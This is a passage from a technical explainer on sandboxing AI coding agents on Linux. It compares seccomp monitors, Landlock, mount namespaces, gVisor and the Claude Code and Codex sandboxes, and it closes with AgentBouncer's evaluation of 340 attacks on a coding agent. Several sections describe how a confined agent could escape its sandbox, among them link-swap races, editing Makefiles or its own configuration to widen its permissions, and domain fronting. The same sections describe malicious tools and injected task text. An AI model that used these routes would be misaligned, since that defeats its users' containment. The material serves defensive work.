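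A monitor can resolve a relative path from the wrong directory even without a container. The manual's sample code for `openat` passes the target's starting-directory argument to the monitor's own `openat` call. This is harmless for an absolute path, but for a relative path, −100 would mean the monitor's working directory, and any other number would be looked up in the monitor's table of open files. A real monitor has to get the directory from the target, for example with `pidfd_getfd` or through `/proc/<thread ID>/cwd`.

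The sample code also marks every injected descriptor to close when the target starts another program. The monitor should do this only if the target asked for it with `O_CLOEXEC`. Otherwise a program that deliberately leaves a file open for its child would stop working.

### Signals and repeated calls

If a signal interrupts the target while the monitor is working, the kernel does not notify the monitor. The monitor may detect the interruption only when its reply fails, and by then it may already have performed the operation.

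Suppose the target calls `mkdir`, the monitor creates the directory, and a signal interrupts the target before the monitor replies. If the target has asked for interrupted calls to restart, the kernel restarts `mkdir` after the signal handler finishes and sends the monitor a new notification. The monitor tries to create the directory again, gets the error "file exists", and passes it to the target, even though the target's own request created the directory. According to the Linux man-pages, even calls that Linux never normally restarts can restart this way.

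Blocking calls are also difficult. If the monitor performs `accept` for the target, it may wait a long time for a connection. Meanwhile, the target may abandon the call, close its socket and try to reuse the port, which the monitor still holds. The manual suggests that the monitor watch the seccomp listener and the socket together, or use a second thread to check whether the notification identifier is still valid.

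A hostile target could use a similar delay to block the monitor. If the target tries to open a named pipe that no other process has open, a single-threaded monitor might wait forever and stop handling other requests. The monitor can avoid this by opening files in non-blocking mode or by handling each request in its own thread.

Since Linux 5.19, a filter can set a flag that makes the target ignore all but fatal signals once the monitor has received the notification. This prevents the repeated `mkdir`, but ordinary signals can no longer interrupt a slow call.

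### Calls that a monitor cannot perform for the target

Delegation works best for calls that return a number or a descriptor. Some other calls, such as `stat`, write information about a file into the target's memory. According to the manual, a monitor can never safely write there, because a signal may have interrupted the call and the target may be using that memory for something else.

Other calls change the process that makes them. If the monitor called `execve`, it would replace itself with the new program and leave the target as it was. `chdir` would change the monitor's working directory, and `clone` would give the monitor a new child. For these calls, the monitor can only refuse the call or reply with continue.

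This matters little for `chdir`, since the monitor can check each file when the target opens it. The monitor faces the race again with `execve`. If Ana wants to allow `git status` but refuse `git push`, another thread can change `status` to `push` after her monitor checks the arguments and before the kernel reads them.

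## Designs in which the check and the use cover the same object

Each race described so far depends on two lookups, one by the monitor and one by the kernel. A design avoids the race by resolving the path once, checking the resulting file, and then using that same file. Ana's agent can still swap a directory for a symbolic link at any moment, but if the swap changes which file the sandbox opens, it also changes which file the sandbox checks.

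A trusted process can ensure that the check and the use cover the same file by opening the file itself, and the kernel can do so by checking the file after finding it. A sandbox can also hide forbidden files so that no path leads to them, or run the program on a second kernel that handles its system calls from start to finish.

### Delegation in Ostia and Plash

Garfinkel's next sandbox after Janus worked by delegation. As Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum explain in *Ostia* (2004), a program in the sandbox opens a file in these steps:

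1. The program calls `open`. A kernel module stops the call and passes control to a library that Ostia has loaded into the program's memory.
2. The library sends the path over a local socket to a monitor outside the sandbox.
3. The monitor checks the path against the policy and opens the file.
4. The monitor sends the descriptor back over the socket.
5. The library returns the descriptor to the program, which then reads and writes the file directly.

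Hostile code can overwrite the library, but the kernel module still blocks `open`, `socket` and similar calls, so a program that does this only loses its way to request files.

Because the library does not need to be trusted, Ostia's developers could move work into it. For example, the library turns `truncate` into a request to open the file, followed by `ftruncate` and `close`, so the monitor needs no rule for `truncate`. Ostia's policy code was half the size of Janus's. Its kernel module had about 200 lines, compared with 1,400 for Janus, and took a few days to write, compared with many weeks.

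Ostia's monitor uses its own copy of the path, its own working directory and its own descriptor table, so the target's threads cannot change them during a check. Ostia could therefore run multithreaded programs, which Janus did not allow. Each process has its own monitor because a shared one could deadlock. While a shared monitor waited for a message on behalf of one process, it could not handle another process's request to send that message.

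A monitor cannot perform `execve` for its target, so Ostia's kernel module added a version of the call that takes a file descriptor. The monitor chooses the program file, and the target runs it. This prevents a race on the program's path but not on its arguments.

Garfinkel and colleagues compared Ostia with the second version of Janus on a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4:

| Test | No sandbox | Janus | Ostia |
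|---|---|---|---|
| One `geteuid` call | 1.00 µs | 9.70 µs | 12.42 µs |
| One `open` call | 3.92 µs | 20.42 µs | 31.16 µs |
| Serving 5,000 web pages | 10.85 s | 10.88 s | 10.90 s |
| Decompressing a 31 MB file | 3.13 s | 3.13 s | 3.13 s |
| Unpacking and building gzip | 8.12 s | 8.78 s | 10.11 s |
| A million opens by one process | 3.90 s | 20.89 s | 31.07 s |
| A million opens by 100 processes | 3.91 s | 375.96 s | 31.87 s |

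Redirecting the call took about 11 of the 31 microseconds for `open`, and the policy decision took about 9. Janus slowed down so much with 100 processes because they all shared one monitor.

The build took 24.5% longer. Builds are an everyday task for a coding agent, although the researchers presented this one as a worst case and "not often of interest in sandboxing scenarios".

Plash, a shell that Mark Seaborn developed in the same period, used delegation with an unmodified kernel. It ran each program in a nearly empty root directory, with a modified C library that sent file requests to a server process. A program that called the kernel directly found only the nearly empty directory. Plash gave each program access to the files that the user had named as command-line arguments and to a set of system files. It needed a small helper with administrator rights to set up the root directory.

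Linux now supplies the kernel part of such a design through user notification. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses it to sandbox agent code without a kernel module or administrator rights. When a program sends a network message to a restricted destination, the monitor checks the address and sends the message from its own copy. In a test with 256-byte messages, the median time for a request and reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The increase is small compared with the time for a call to a language model over the internet, which is at least a tenth of a second.

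Sandlock also addresses the `execve` race. Before it reads the arguments, it uses `ptrace` to stop every thread and process that could write to the target's memory. If it cannot stop them all, it refuses the call. Stopping threads can make other calls hang, but a successful `execve` ends the process's other threads anyway.

With this method, Ana's monitor could reliably distinguish `git status` from `git push`. Hostile code can still rename a tool or bring its own version, so Wang and Zheng regard argument checks as a way to observe a program and rely on other mechanisms to contain it.

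### Safe lookups in the trusted process

Delegation moves the path lookup into the monitor, where races can still occur. If Ana's monitor approves `/work/project/out/report.txt` and then calls plain `openat`, the agent can replace `out` with a link between the two steps. Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a carelessly written monitor would have the same file races as any other carelessly written program. Ostia's monitor had to follow the operating system's conventions for safe file access, and it changed its own working directory as part of checking a path.

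Since version 5.6, Linux has offered a simpler method, the `openat2` system call. Ana's monitor opens `/work/project` once, before the agent starts, and keeps the descriptor. For each request, it removes the `/work/project` prefix from the path and passes the rest to `openat2` with the descriptor and one of two options. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if the lookup would leave the directory. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the directory as the root of the file system for that lookup.

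| Path after the prefix | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
|---|---|---|
| `out/report.txt`, where `out` is a directory | opens the file | opens the file |
| `out/report.txt`, where `out` is a link to `build` | opens `build/report.txt` | opens `build/report.txt` |
| `out/report.txt`, where `out` is a link to `/home/ana/.ssh` | fails | looks in `/work/project/home/ana/.ssh` |
| `../notes.txt` | fails | looks for `/work/project/notes.txt` |

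The kernel applies the option at every step of the lookup, so it does not matter when the agent creates the link. If another process renames a directory while the kernel is handling `..`, and the kernel cannot verify that the lookup stayed inside the allowed directory, the call fails with `EAGAIN` and the monitor can retry. The monitor should limit its retries because a hostile process could keep renaming directories.

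`RESOLVE_BENEATH` also rejects symbolic links that contain an absolute path back into the project, which some build tools create. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` follows these links to the wrong place because it treats the project directory as the root. This behavior suits container software, where absolute links are supposed to start from the container's root.

Neither option can express a rule such as "read anything except `/home/ana/.ssh`". To enforce such a rule, the monitor can open the path with `O_PATH`, which returns a descriptor for the file without opening its contents. It then looks up the file's location and, if the policy permits, opens the same file through the descriptor's entry in `/proc/self/fd`. A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, could make a key in that directory appear to be somewhere else, so the monitor must also prevent the agent from creating hard links to the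 key.

Linux has no call that deletes a file by its descriptor, so the monitor has to open the parent directory safely and then call `unlinkat` with the directory's descriptor and the file's name. Another process might put a different file under that name just before the deletion, but if Ana's policy lets the agent delete anything in the directory, the agent gains nothing from the race.

The `mount` call has no option like `RESOLVE_BENEATH` for either of its two path names. Naeem and Henry point out that a library that returns a safe path as a string cannot fix this, because an attacker can change the path's components before the program uses the string.

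A newer set of calls works with descriptors. The program opens the source and the destination with `openat2`, uses `open_tree` to make a detached copy of the source mount, and attaches the copy to the destination's descriptor with `move_mount`. The container runtime crun instead opens the destination with `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` and passes `mount` that descriptor's path in `/proc/self/fd`. This is still a path name, but it leads to the directory that crun has already opened.

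### LSM hooks and BPF programs

The kernel can check the file during the original call, without a second process. When the script opens an existing file, the kernel copies the path and follows it to the file. It then calls an LSM hook, which passes that file to each active security module. If any module denies access, the call fails. Otherwise, the kernel returns a descriptor for the same file. When the script creates a file, the hook receives the parent directory and the new name, and the kernel holds a lock that keeps other processes from changing the directory's entries. Opening a file through io_uring triggers the same hooks.

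The SELinux security module identifies a file by a label stored with it, while AppArmor uses a path that it works out from the file the kernel found. In both, an administrator normally sets the policy for the whole machine.

Since Linux 5.7, an administrator can also attach eBPF programs to these hooks. Such a program can keep state, so it can enforce the rule that defeated seccomp filters earlier, under which Ana's agent may use the network only until it reads a secret:

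1. The agent opens a secret file, and the program at the file-opening hook recognises the file.
2. The program marks the agent's whole group of processes in a map before the kernel returns the descriptor.
3. When a marked process tries to create a socket, connect or send data, programs at the network hooks refuse.

The mark is set before any process in the group can get the secret, so no process can have the secret while it still has network access. The send hook is necessary because the agent may already have a connection.

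LSM programs add little processing overhead. In tests by Houssel and colleagues, LSM programs that recorded events increased processor time by 0.89% for a network workload and by 1.13% for a workload that started 50,000 processes.

Ana cannot use this design from an ordinary account. Wang and Zheng avoided it because, they write, loading an LSM program generally requires administrator rights or a special capability.

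### How Landlock checks a file

Landlock gives ordinary users access to LSM checks, with fixed rules instead of programs. One of its guiding principles in the Linux kernel documentation is to control access to kernel objects instead of filtering system calls. Ana's launcher would use it as follows:

1. It creates a ruleset that lists the actions to restrict, such as reading, writing, creating and deleting files. Landlock will deny every listed action unless a rule allows it.
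2. It opens each permitted directory and adds a rule that contains the directory's descriptor and the allowed actions.
3. It sets `no_new_privs` and applies the ruleset to itself.
4. It starts the agent, which inherits the restrictions.

The path matters only in step 2. The rule belongs to the directory the launcher opened, so it still applies if someone renames that directory and does not apply to a different directory that later takes the old name.

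When the agent opens a file, Landlock starts from the file the kernel found and goes up through its parent directories, collecting the rights the rules grant. Suppose a thread has replaced `/work/project/out` with a link to `/home/ana/.ssh`. The kernel follows the link, and Landlock checks `.ssh`, `/home/ana`, `/home` and the root directory. No rule on these directories allows writing, so the call fails. The rule for `/work/project` does not apply because that directory does not contain the file.

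*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) states that within one ruleset, a single rule anywhere on the path from a file up to the root is enough to grant access. A ruleset therefore cannot allow reading in `/home/ana` but exclude `.ssh`. Ana has to list the other directories in her home that the agent may read, and the list will not include directories she creates there later.

A process can add rulesets, up to a total of 16, but can never remove one. It can access a file only if all of them permit it. New threads and processes inherit the restrictions, but they apply to other existing threads only if the launcher sets a flag added in version 8 of the interface.

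### Renamed files and open descriptors

Landlock blocks a process from moving or hard-linking a file into another directory if that would give the process new rights to the file. The agent therefore cannot link Ana's SSH key into the project and read it there. The same rule covers directories, whose renaming the Janus developers had struggled to control.

Landlock's checks have had at least one serious bug. A bind mount makes a directory appear in a second place. If a directory was moved out of a bind mount, a process could sometimes widen its rights by renaming or linking files. Salaün lists the fix among Landlock's errata.

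Landlock does not restrict files that a process opened before it applied the ruleset. If Ana's launcher has her SSH key open and passes the descriptor to the agent, the agent can read the key. The launcher should close every descriptor that the agent does not need. Because of this exception, a monitor outside the sandbox can also open an approved file and give the agent its descriptor, even if no Landlock rule covers the file.

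### What Landlock leaves open

Landlock cannot yet restrict several calls that act on files, including `stat`, `chmod`, `chown`, `setxattr` and `utime`. Under Landlock, the agent could not read Ana's SSH key, but it could find out the key's size or make it readable to other users on the machine. A seccomp filter could block `chmod` altogether, but package managers use that call to make scripts executable.

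The network rules cover TCP and UDP ports but not addresses. If Ana allows port 443 for the package registry, the agent can connect to port 443 on any server.

Landlock's rules for a directory also apply to its bind mounts, but not to a combined directory made from it with OverlayFS. The combined directory needs its own rules. Many containers use OverlayFS to place a writable layer over a read-only one.

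How much Landlock covers depends on the kernel. These versions of its interface added restrictions that matter for Ana's policy:

| Version | Addition |
|---|---|
| 1 | reading, writing, creating, deleting and executing files |
| 2 | control over moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | truncating files |
| 4 | TCP ports |
| 6 | signals and abstract Unix sockets, which have no file name |
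| 9 | Unix sockets that have a file name |
| 10 | UDP ports |
| 12 | capabilities and namespaces |

Landlock version 9 blocked a way around the rule about SSH keys. Many users run `ssh-agent`, which keeps unlocked keys in memory and signs login requests that arrive over a Unix socket. Before version 9, Landlock did not stop a sandboxed program from connecting to such a socket by name and using Ana's key without reading the key file.

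Linux 7.2 has version 10 of Landlock, according to *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, a patch series from July 2026. Version 11, which Linux merged in August from Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, lets a program set `no_new_privs` and apply its Landlock ruleset in one step. The October documentation describes version 12, whose namespace rules also apply to `clone3`. Landlock can therefore refuse a new user namespace without blocking `clone3` for ordinary threads, which a seccomp filter cannot do.

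Salaün recommends that programs use whatever restrictions the kernel supports and continue without the rest. This is reasonable when Landlock is an extra precaution, but it is risky for Ana, because on a kernel that supports only Landlock version 2, the agent could still empty any file she has permission to write. Sandlock instead refuses to run with any Landlock version older than 6.

### A supervisor for Landlock

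A coding agent often needs a file that nobody listed in advance, and Landlock can only refuse access to it. In March 2025, Tingmao Wang's *[RFC PATCH 0/9] Landlock supervise* proposed a mode in which another process could respond to such requests, for example by asking the user. In Wang's demonstration, which Handa (2025) quotes in the same discussion, `ls /` pauses while the user chooses between "yes", "always" and "no".

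Linux already had a related interface for monitoring files, fanotify, which can pause an attempt to open a file until a listener allows or denies it. Wang objected that fanotify could not do this for creating, deleting, renaming or linking files and was not designed for unprivileged programs. Kara (2025), a fanotify developer, replied that supporting the missing operations was not a problem in principle and was planned.

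By October 2026, the supervisor was still a proposal. In a talk abstract for Linux Security Summit Europe, Wang (2026) reports that Linux 7.2 includes the first of the planned extensions. This appears to be an option that keeps selected denials out of the log. For immediate use, Wang has written libturnstile, a library that combines bind mounts with seccomp user notification.

In the design Wang describes there, the supervisor learns of a denied access and changes the policy before the request continues. This could make user prompts much safer. If the agent swaps a link while Ana is reading the prompt, and the kernel then checks the file again under the new policy, Landlock refuses access because Ana has not approved the file the link now points to.

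### A view without the forbidden files

Ana's launcher can use a mount namespace to build a small directory tree that is all the agent sees:

1. It creates a user namespace, which gives it the right to mount things inside the sandbox, and a mount namespace.
2. It sets up a new root directory and makes `/usr` and other system directories appear there as read-only bind mounts.
3. It adds `/work/project` as a writable bind mount.
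4. It switches to the new root, detaches the old one, gives up its privileges and starts the agent.

Ana's SSH key is still on the disk, but no path in the agent's view leads to it. If the agent makes `out` a link to `/home/ana/.ssh`, the kernel looks for that path in the new tree and finds nothing. No monitor compares strings, so there is no check for a second thread to race. The arrangement also covers the operations that Landlock does not restrict, because `stat` cannot find the key and `chmod` fails on a read-only mount.

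Exceptions are easy to make with a mount namespace, unlike with a Landlock ruleset. The launcher can make all of `/home/ana` visible and then hide `.ssh` by mounting an empty directory over it.

The main danger is a descriptor from outside the sandbox. If the launcher leaves a directory from the old tree open, the agent can start a lookup there and use `..` to reach the rest of the old file system. Landlock would still check each file the agent opened this way, which is a good reason to use it as well. The `/proc` directories of outside processes can also lead to their file systems, so sandboxes usually give the agent its own set of process IDs.

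The launcher also has to build the tree safely, since the runc races arose during this kind of set-up. Ana's launcher should finish building the tree before any of the agent's processes start, and it should use file descriptors to refer to directories that an earlier run could have changed.

Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because of the kernel code they expose. Salaün warns that namespaces "are not designed for access-control" and lack fine-grained restrictions. A bind mount can be read-only or writable, but it cannot let the agent create files while preventing it from deleting them.

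### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and Linux. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that implements Linux system calls itself. When the script calls `openat`, gVisor handles the call as follows:

1. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can carry it out.
2. The Sentry copies the path from the program's memory.
3. The Sentry resolves the path in its own record of directories and mounts, including any symbolic links.
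4. If the file is on the host, the Sentry or a helper process opens it relative to a directory descriptor, without letting the host follow links.
5. The Sentry returns a descriptor number from its own table.

The host's kernel never reads the path in the program's memory, so a second thread cannot make gVisor and Linux read different strings. The Sentry also maintains the working directories and descriptor tables itself, rather than keeping a copy of the host's records that could become outdated, as Janus's did. A process on the host can still rearrange a shared directory, which is why step 4 avoids following links there.

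gVisor limits access to files much as a mount namespace does, by making only selected directories available. Its additional benefit is protection for the host's kernel. The program's calls go to the Sentry, which itself can use only a limited set of host system calls, enforced by a seccomp filter. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in what remains reachable.

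This protection slows down programs that make many system calls, and some programs depend on details that gVisor does not reproduce. Wang and Zheng mention both problems for build tools. They put gVisor's start-up time at about 200 milliseconds, compared with about 30 for tools based on mount namespaces and 6 for Sandlock. The longer start-up would noticeably slow an agent that starts a new sandbox for every short command.

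### Comparing the designs

These designs can be combined. Sandlock uses Landlock to enforce fixed file rules and sends a call to its monitor only when the decision depends on something known at run time.

| Design | Syntactic races (changed bytes) | Semantic races (changed meaning) | Cost per call | Privilege needed | Can policy depend on run-time data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | removed for calls that the monitor performs | removed if the monitor resolves paths safely | a switch to the monitor and back, about 15,000 cycles in the test by Jia and colleagues | none with user notification; Ostia needed a kernel module | yes |
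| BPF programs on LSM hooks | removed | removed if the program checks the object itself | a short program in the kernel | administrator rights or a special capability | yes, including earlier events |
| Landlock | removed | removed for the operations it covers | a check in the kernel when a file is opened or changed | none | no; a supervisor is under discussion |
| Mount namespace | none, because it checks no strings | links cannot lead outside the view; outside descriptors can | almost none | none where user namespaces are available | no; the launcher fixes the view in advance |
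| gVisor | removed | removed inside the sandbox; shared host directories need safe lookups | high for programs that make many system calls | none where user namespaces are available | possible in principle, but file access normally follows a fixed set of mounts |

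## File and path rules in sandboxes for AI agents

So far, Ana's policy has had two rules: her agent may write only under the project, and it may not read her SSH keys. Users of coding agents may also want to protect one file inside the project, limit which programs run, or control the network. The table gives six such rules:

| Rule | Layer that can enforce it | What a seccomp filter alone can do |
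|---|---|---|
| Write only under `/work/project` | a mount namespace or Landlock | allow all opening for writing, or none |
| Never read SSH keys | a mount namespace, or Landlock with a list of readable directories | allow all opening for reading, or none |
| Never change `/work/project/deploy.yml` | a mount namespace | allow all opening for writing, or none |
| Run only git | Landlock for the program file; a monitor that freezes the target's memory for the arguments | allow all new programs, or none |
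| Connect only to one host | a network namespace with a proxy, or a monitor that connects for the target | allow all internet sockets, or none |
| No network after reading a secret | BPF programs on LSM hooks, or separate processes with different limits | refuse internet sockets from the start, or from a point the program chooses |

### What Claude Code and Codex use

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, rely on the operating system to enforce their file rules. On Linux, both run shell commands through bubblewrap, a tool that builds a mount namespace without administrator rights. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. The rules also apply to scripts and programs that a command starts, as Anthropic explains in *Beyond permission prompts*.

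According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a README from April 2026, Codex builds the command's view of the disk in layers:

1. It mounts the whole file system read-only.
2. It mounts the project and any other permitted directories as writable.
3. It mounts protected paths inside them, such as `.git` and `.codex`, as read-only again.

Landlock remains in Codex as an older alternative that users can switch on. Codex uses it only for policies simple enough for the old rule format. It still uses bubblewrap for a policy with a read-only directory inside a writable one.

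Seccomp plays a smaller role in both products. Codex installs a seccomp filter for network calls. If the user routes traffic through a proxy, helper processes relay it, and the filter stops the command from creating Unix sockets once the relay is running. In April 2026, OpenAI added `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev` to the calls the filter blocks, because another process with the same user ID might have used them to read or change a helper's memory.

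Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which a sandboxed program could use to get a process outside the sandbox to act for it. Access to Docker's socket, for example, effectively gives access to the whole machine. A Claude Code setting lists permitted socket paths, but according to *Network & Proxy*, a copy of the settings reference, Linux installations ignore the list because the filter cannot inspect the path.

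Signing a Git commit normally requires `gpg-agent`, a background process that holds the signing key and answers over a Unix socket. According to Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* page, Magpie's developers gave the sandbox read and write access to the directories that contain the socket, but signing still failed because the filter had already blocked the creation of a socket. They advise running such commands outside the sandbox, so a filter that is too coarse for one operation leads to the command running without any of the sandbox's other restrictions.

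Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. If Ana blocks sandboxed commands from reading `.ssh`, she needs a separate permission rule to block the Read tool too. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless she changes a setting. Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* page.

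### Writing only under the project

A writable mount or a Landlock rule enforces this restriction no matter what links the agent creates. The writable area has to be slightly larger than the project. Compilers and test tools need somewhere to write temporary files, so Claude Code adds a temporary directory for each user and points the `TMPDIR` variable at it. If the project is a linked Git worktree, which is an extra working copy that shares another copy's repository, Git also has to write to the main repository's `.git` directory.

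The agent can still cause changes elsewhere through files it is allowed to write, without breaking the rule or exploiting a race. If it edits the project's Makefile and Ana later runs `make` in her own terminal, the commands in the Makefile run outside the sandbox with all of Ana's access.

Anthropic closes some of these routes by denying writes to files from which other programs load code or settings. These include Git hooks, shell startup files, editor settings and Claude Code's own configuration, which the agent could otherwise edit to grant itself more permissions. Blocking writes to Makefiles is impractical because editing them is often part of the agent's task.

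### Never reading SSH keys

Ana has to add this rule herself. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the entire disk, and Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block. Codex also lets commands read the whole file system by default, but OpenAI says users can deny reads for exact paths or for patterns such as `**/*.env`.

Codex lists the files that match a pattern before it starts the sandbox, and hides those files. If another program writes a matching file into the project while the command is running, that file is not on the list, so it is not hidden. An exact rule for the directory `/home/ana/.ssh` does not have this problem.

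If the sandbox hides Ana's SSH key files and blocks the `ssh-agent` socket, `git push` cannot log in to a server over SSH. On Linux, Claude Code can avoid this problem for access tokens by giving the command a placeholder instead of the token. A proxy outside the sandbox then inserts the real token into requests to permitted hosts. This works because programs send tokens as text. It does not work for SSH keys, because a program uses the key to compute a signature on Ana's machine and never sends the key itself.

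### Protecting one file inside the project

Landlock is a poor fit for the third rule, because a ruleset that allows writing in `/work/project` cannot exclude `deploy.yml`. Ana could instead grant access to every other file and directory in the project, but then the agent could not create new files at the top level.

Mounts allow such exceptions, even nested ones. In OpenAI's example, `/repo` is writable, `/repo/a` is inaccessible and `/repo/a/b` is writable again.

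A mount can only cover an existing file or directory, so protecting a file that does not exist yet takes an extra step. Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder and removes it after the command finishes. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays behind, and Claude Code may later be unable to save its own settings there. Codex instead mounts `/dev/null` over the first missing part of the path. It does the same if part of a protected path is a symbolic link.

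Mounting a file read-only protects its contents, and the kernel blocks renaming or deleting a mount point. But if the file is in a subdirectory, the agent may be able to rename the subdirectory and create a new one under the old name, with its own version of the file inside. The original file would be intact, but a program opening the old path would get the agent's version. Protecting the whole top-level directory, as Codex does with `.git`, prevents this.

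The rule also breaks legitimate uses of `git checkout` and `git merge`, which replace files and so fail if a protected file differs between two branches.

### Running only git

Landlock can control which files a process may execute, so Ana's launcher could permit git's program files and refuse everything else. But git starts other programs, including hooks, text editors and SSH, and parts of it stop working if Ana leaves them out. If she includes an interpreter such as Python, the agent can use it to run any script it can read.

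Few coding agents could work under this rule anyway, because they have to run compilers and tests. Ana gets more protection from limiting which files and hosts any program can reach, whatever its name.

### Why approving a command's text does not fix what it will do

Before running a command, many agents compare its text with a list of rules or show it to the user. Codex has rules that allow, prompt for or forbid running a command outside the sandbox, depending on how the command begins. Claude Code has similar rules and a list of commands that may run outside the sandbox.

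A command's text contains the program's name and arguments, but its effect also depends on which file the name leads to, the environment variables, and the contents of any scripts and configuration files. For example, Claude Code does not automatically approve `FOO=bar npm test` even inside the sandbox, because a variable in front of a command can change which program runs.

Suppose Ana lets `docker compose up` run outside the sandbox, a case Anthropic warns about. The command starts whatever the project's compose file describes, and the agent can edit that file. As in a file race, the change can happen between the approval and the run, but here the agent may have hours to make it. Rules that match command text can also miss commands Ana meant to cover. In Claude Code, a rule for `docker` does not match a script that calls Docker.

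In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) measured how well checks of this kind work. They built 340 attacks on a coding agent working on real software bugs. In a quarter of the attacks, the agent had a tool that worked as described but also did something harmful. One such tool, `validate_patch`, checked a patch and then deleted a system file.

AgentSpec, which compares each tool call with fixed patterns, let 89% of the attacks that used malicious tools succeed. Drift, which uses language models to check whether each call fits a plan, let all of them succeed because the text of the calls looked harmless. AgentSpec did better against other attacks, partly because one of its rules refused every command that started Python. In runs without an attack, about 26% of the agent's harmless tool calls failed under AgentSpec.

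### Connecting only to one host

Landlock can restrict network connections by port but not by address. Claude Code on Linux therefore runs each command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, which compares the requested host name with the user's list. Tools that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database drivers, cannot connect. Codex disables network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page.

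Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and by default does not inspect encrypted connections. A program might name a permitted host and then reach a different site through the same provider, a technique called domain fronting. For users who need stronger guarantees, Anthropic suggests a proxy that decrypts traffic. Even with such a proxy, a rule that names only the host does not control what the agent sends there. If Ana permits `github.com`, hostile code may be able to upload her files to an attacker's repository.

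Sandlock checks addresses instead. It looks up the permitted host names once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the results, so an attacker cannot redirect a name later. Because one address can serve many sites, Wang and Zheng added optional rules on the host, method and path of web requests. To apply these rules to encrypted requests, the program has to accept a certificate issued by the sandbox.

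### No network after reading a secret

A coding agent usually sends what it reads to a language model over the internet. If Ana applied this rule to the agent itself, the agent would stop working as soon as it read the secret. She can apply it to the commands the agent runs, but their output still goes to the model's provider. Joos and Pradel assume that the provider is trustworthy, but Ana has to decide that separately, whichever sandbox she uses.

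BPF programs on LSM hooks can enforce the rule for the commands if Ana has administrator rights. Sandlock can approximate the rule without those rights. The program that starts a sandbox can supply a function that Sandlock calls when the target makes certain system calls, and this function can withdraw network access during a run. But Sandlock avoids races on paths by not passing paths to the function, so the function cannot detect when a command opens the secret file. It could instead withdraw network access earlier, for instance when the agent starts the test program.

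Sandlock can also divide a task into stages, each with its own limits, and connect them with pipes. In an example from Wang and Zheng, the first stage reads a file in `/opt/data` and passes the contents to a second stage, which has no access to that directory. Ana could give one stage access to the network and another access to her private files, and neither stage would need a record of earlier calls.

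However, Sandlock does not check what passes through the pipe. If the stage that has the secret sends it to the stage that has network access, the rule fails. The same can happen through any file that both stages can reach.

### Sandlock's division of work

Sandlock leaves fixed rules to Landlock and passes a call to its monitor only if the decision depends on the call's details, such as the address given to `connect`. The monitor then makes the connection on the program's behalf. If no layer can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

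For `execve`, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that shares the target's memory. A new process could appear while Sandlock is looking for the existing ones, so it also traces each call that creates a thread or process and registers the child before the child runs any code. Some Linux installations block the `ptrace` requests that this requires, and Sandlock then refuses the call with `EPERM`.

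Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a six-core AMD machine running Linux 6.18. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. The database Redis handled about 75,000 writes per second with or without it. The slowest 1% of round trips for network messages that the monitor sends took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without Sandlock. Creating a process took about 530 microseconds, mostly because of the tracing.

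They also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforced its policies:

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing outside the permitted directories | refused |
| Reading and writing inside them | allowed |
| Connecting to an unlisted host and to a listed one | refused; allowed |
| Reading a private directory from a stage without access and from one with access | refused; allowed |
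| Exceeding the limits on processes and memory | blocked |

All ten deterministic checks correctly showed whether an action was allowed or refused, but none tested for races. Wang and Zheng report no experiment in which a second thread changed an argument during a decision. Instead, they reason from the design that races are prevented. Their reasoning is good for calls that the monitor performs from its own copy of the arguments, but ordinary checks would probably miss a mistake in the code, such as a process that Sandlock failed to freeze. A test that holds the call while an argument changes, as Chronos does, could reveal such a mistake.

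### A language model as the judge: AgentBouncer

Sandlock still needs somebody to write the policy. In AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel published in November 2026, a language model decides whether a system call makes sense for the current task:

1. A seccomp filter passes calls that involve files, programs, the network or other processes to AgentBouncer before the kernel runs them.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match among 60 general rules, and then for an approval that the model has given to a whole directory.
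3. If it finds nothing, it sends the request to the model, together with the user's task, the agent's current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.
4. The model judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the surer it has to be that the request is safe.
5. AgentBouncer allows the call or returns a permission error.

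For example, the model should let the agent add a line to `~/.bashrc` if the user asked to change the search path, but not if the task is to update a README.

Without protection, 99.41% of the 340 attacks succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 36 attacks (10.59%) did. The agent solved about as many of its bug-fixing tasks as before, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed in runs without an attack. AgentSentinel, which also uses a language model but judges events after they happen, let 33.82% of attacks succeed. In 24 of those, it killed the process only after the attack had taken full effect.

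When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything outside the general rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks. The model took 3.3 seconds per decision, but it made only about eight of the 28,167 decisions in an average task. The average time for a task rose from 60 to 108 seconds.

AgentBouncer makes Ana's rule about SSH keys less strict. The model is instructed to refuse access to private keys unless the task explicitly requires them, so text an attacker has slipped into the task might influence the decision. Attacks that placed text in the task succeeded 14% of the time and the others 7%, though most successful attacks took actions that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The model also sees which file a program is trying to write but not the new contents. Five of the 20 attacks that tried to add malicious code to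 `~/.bashrc` succeeded.

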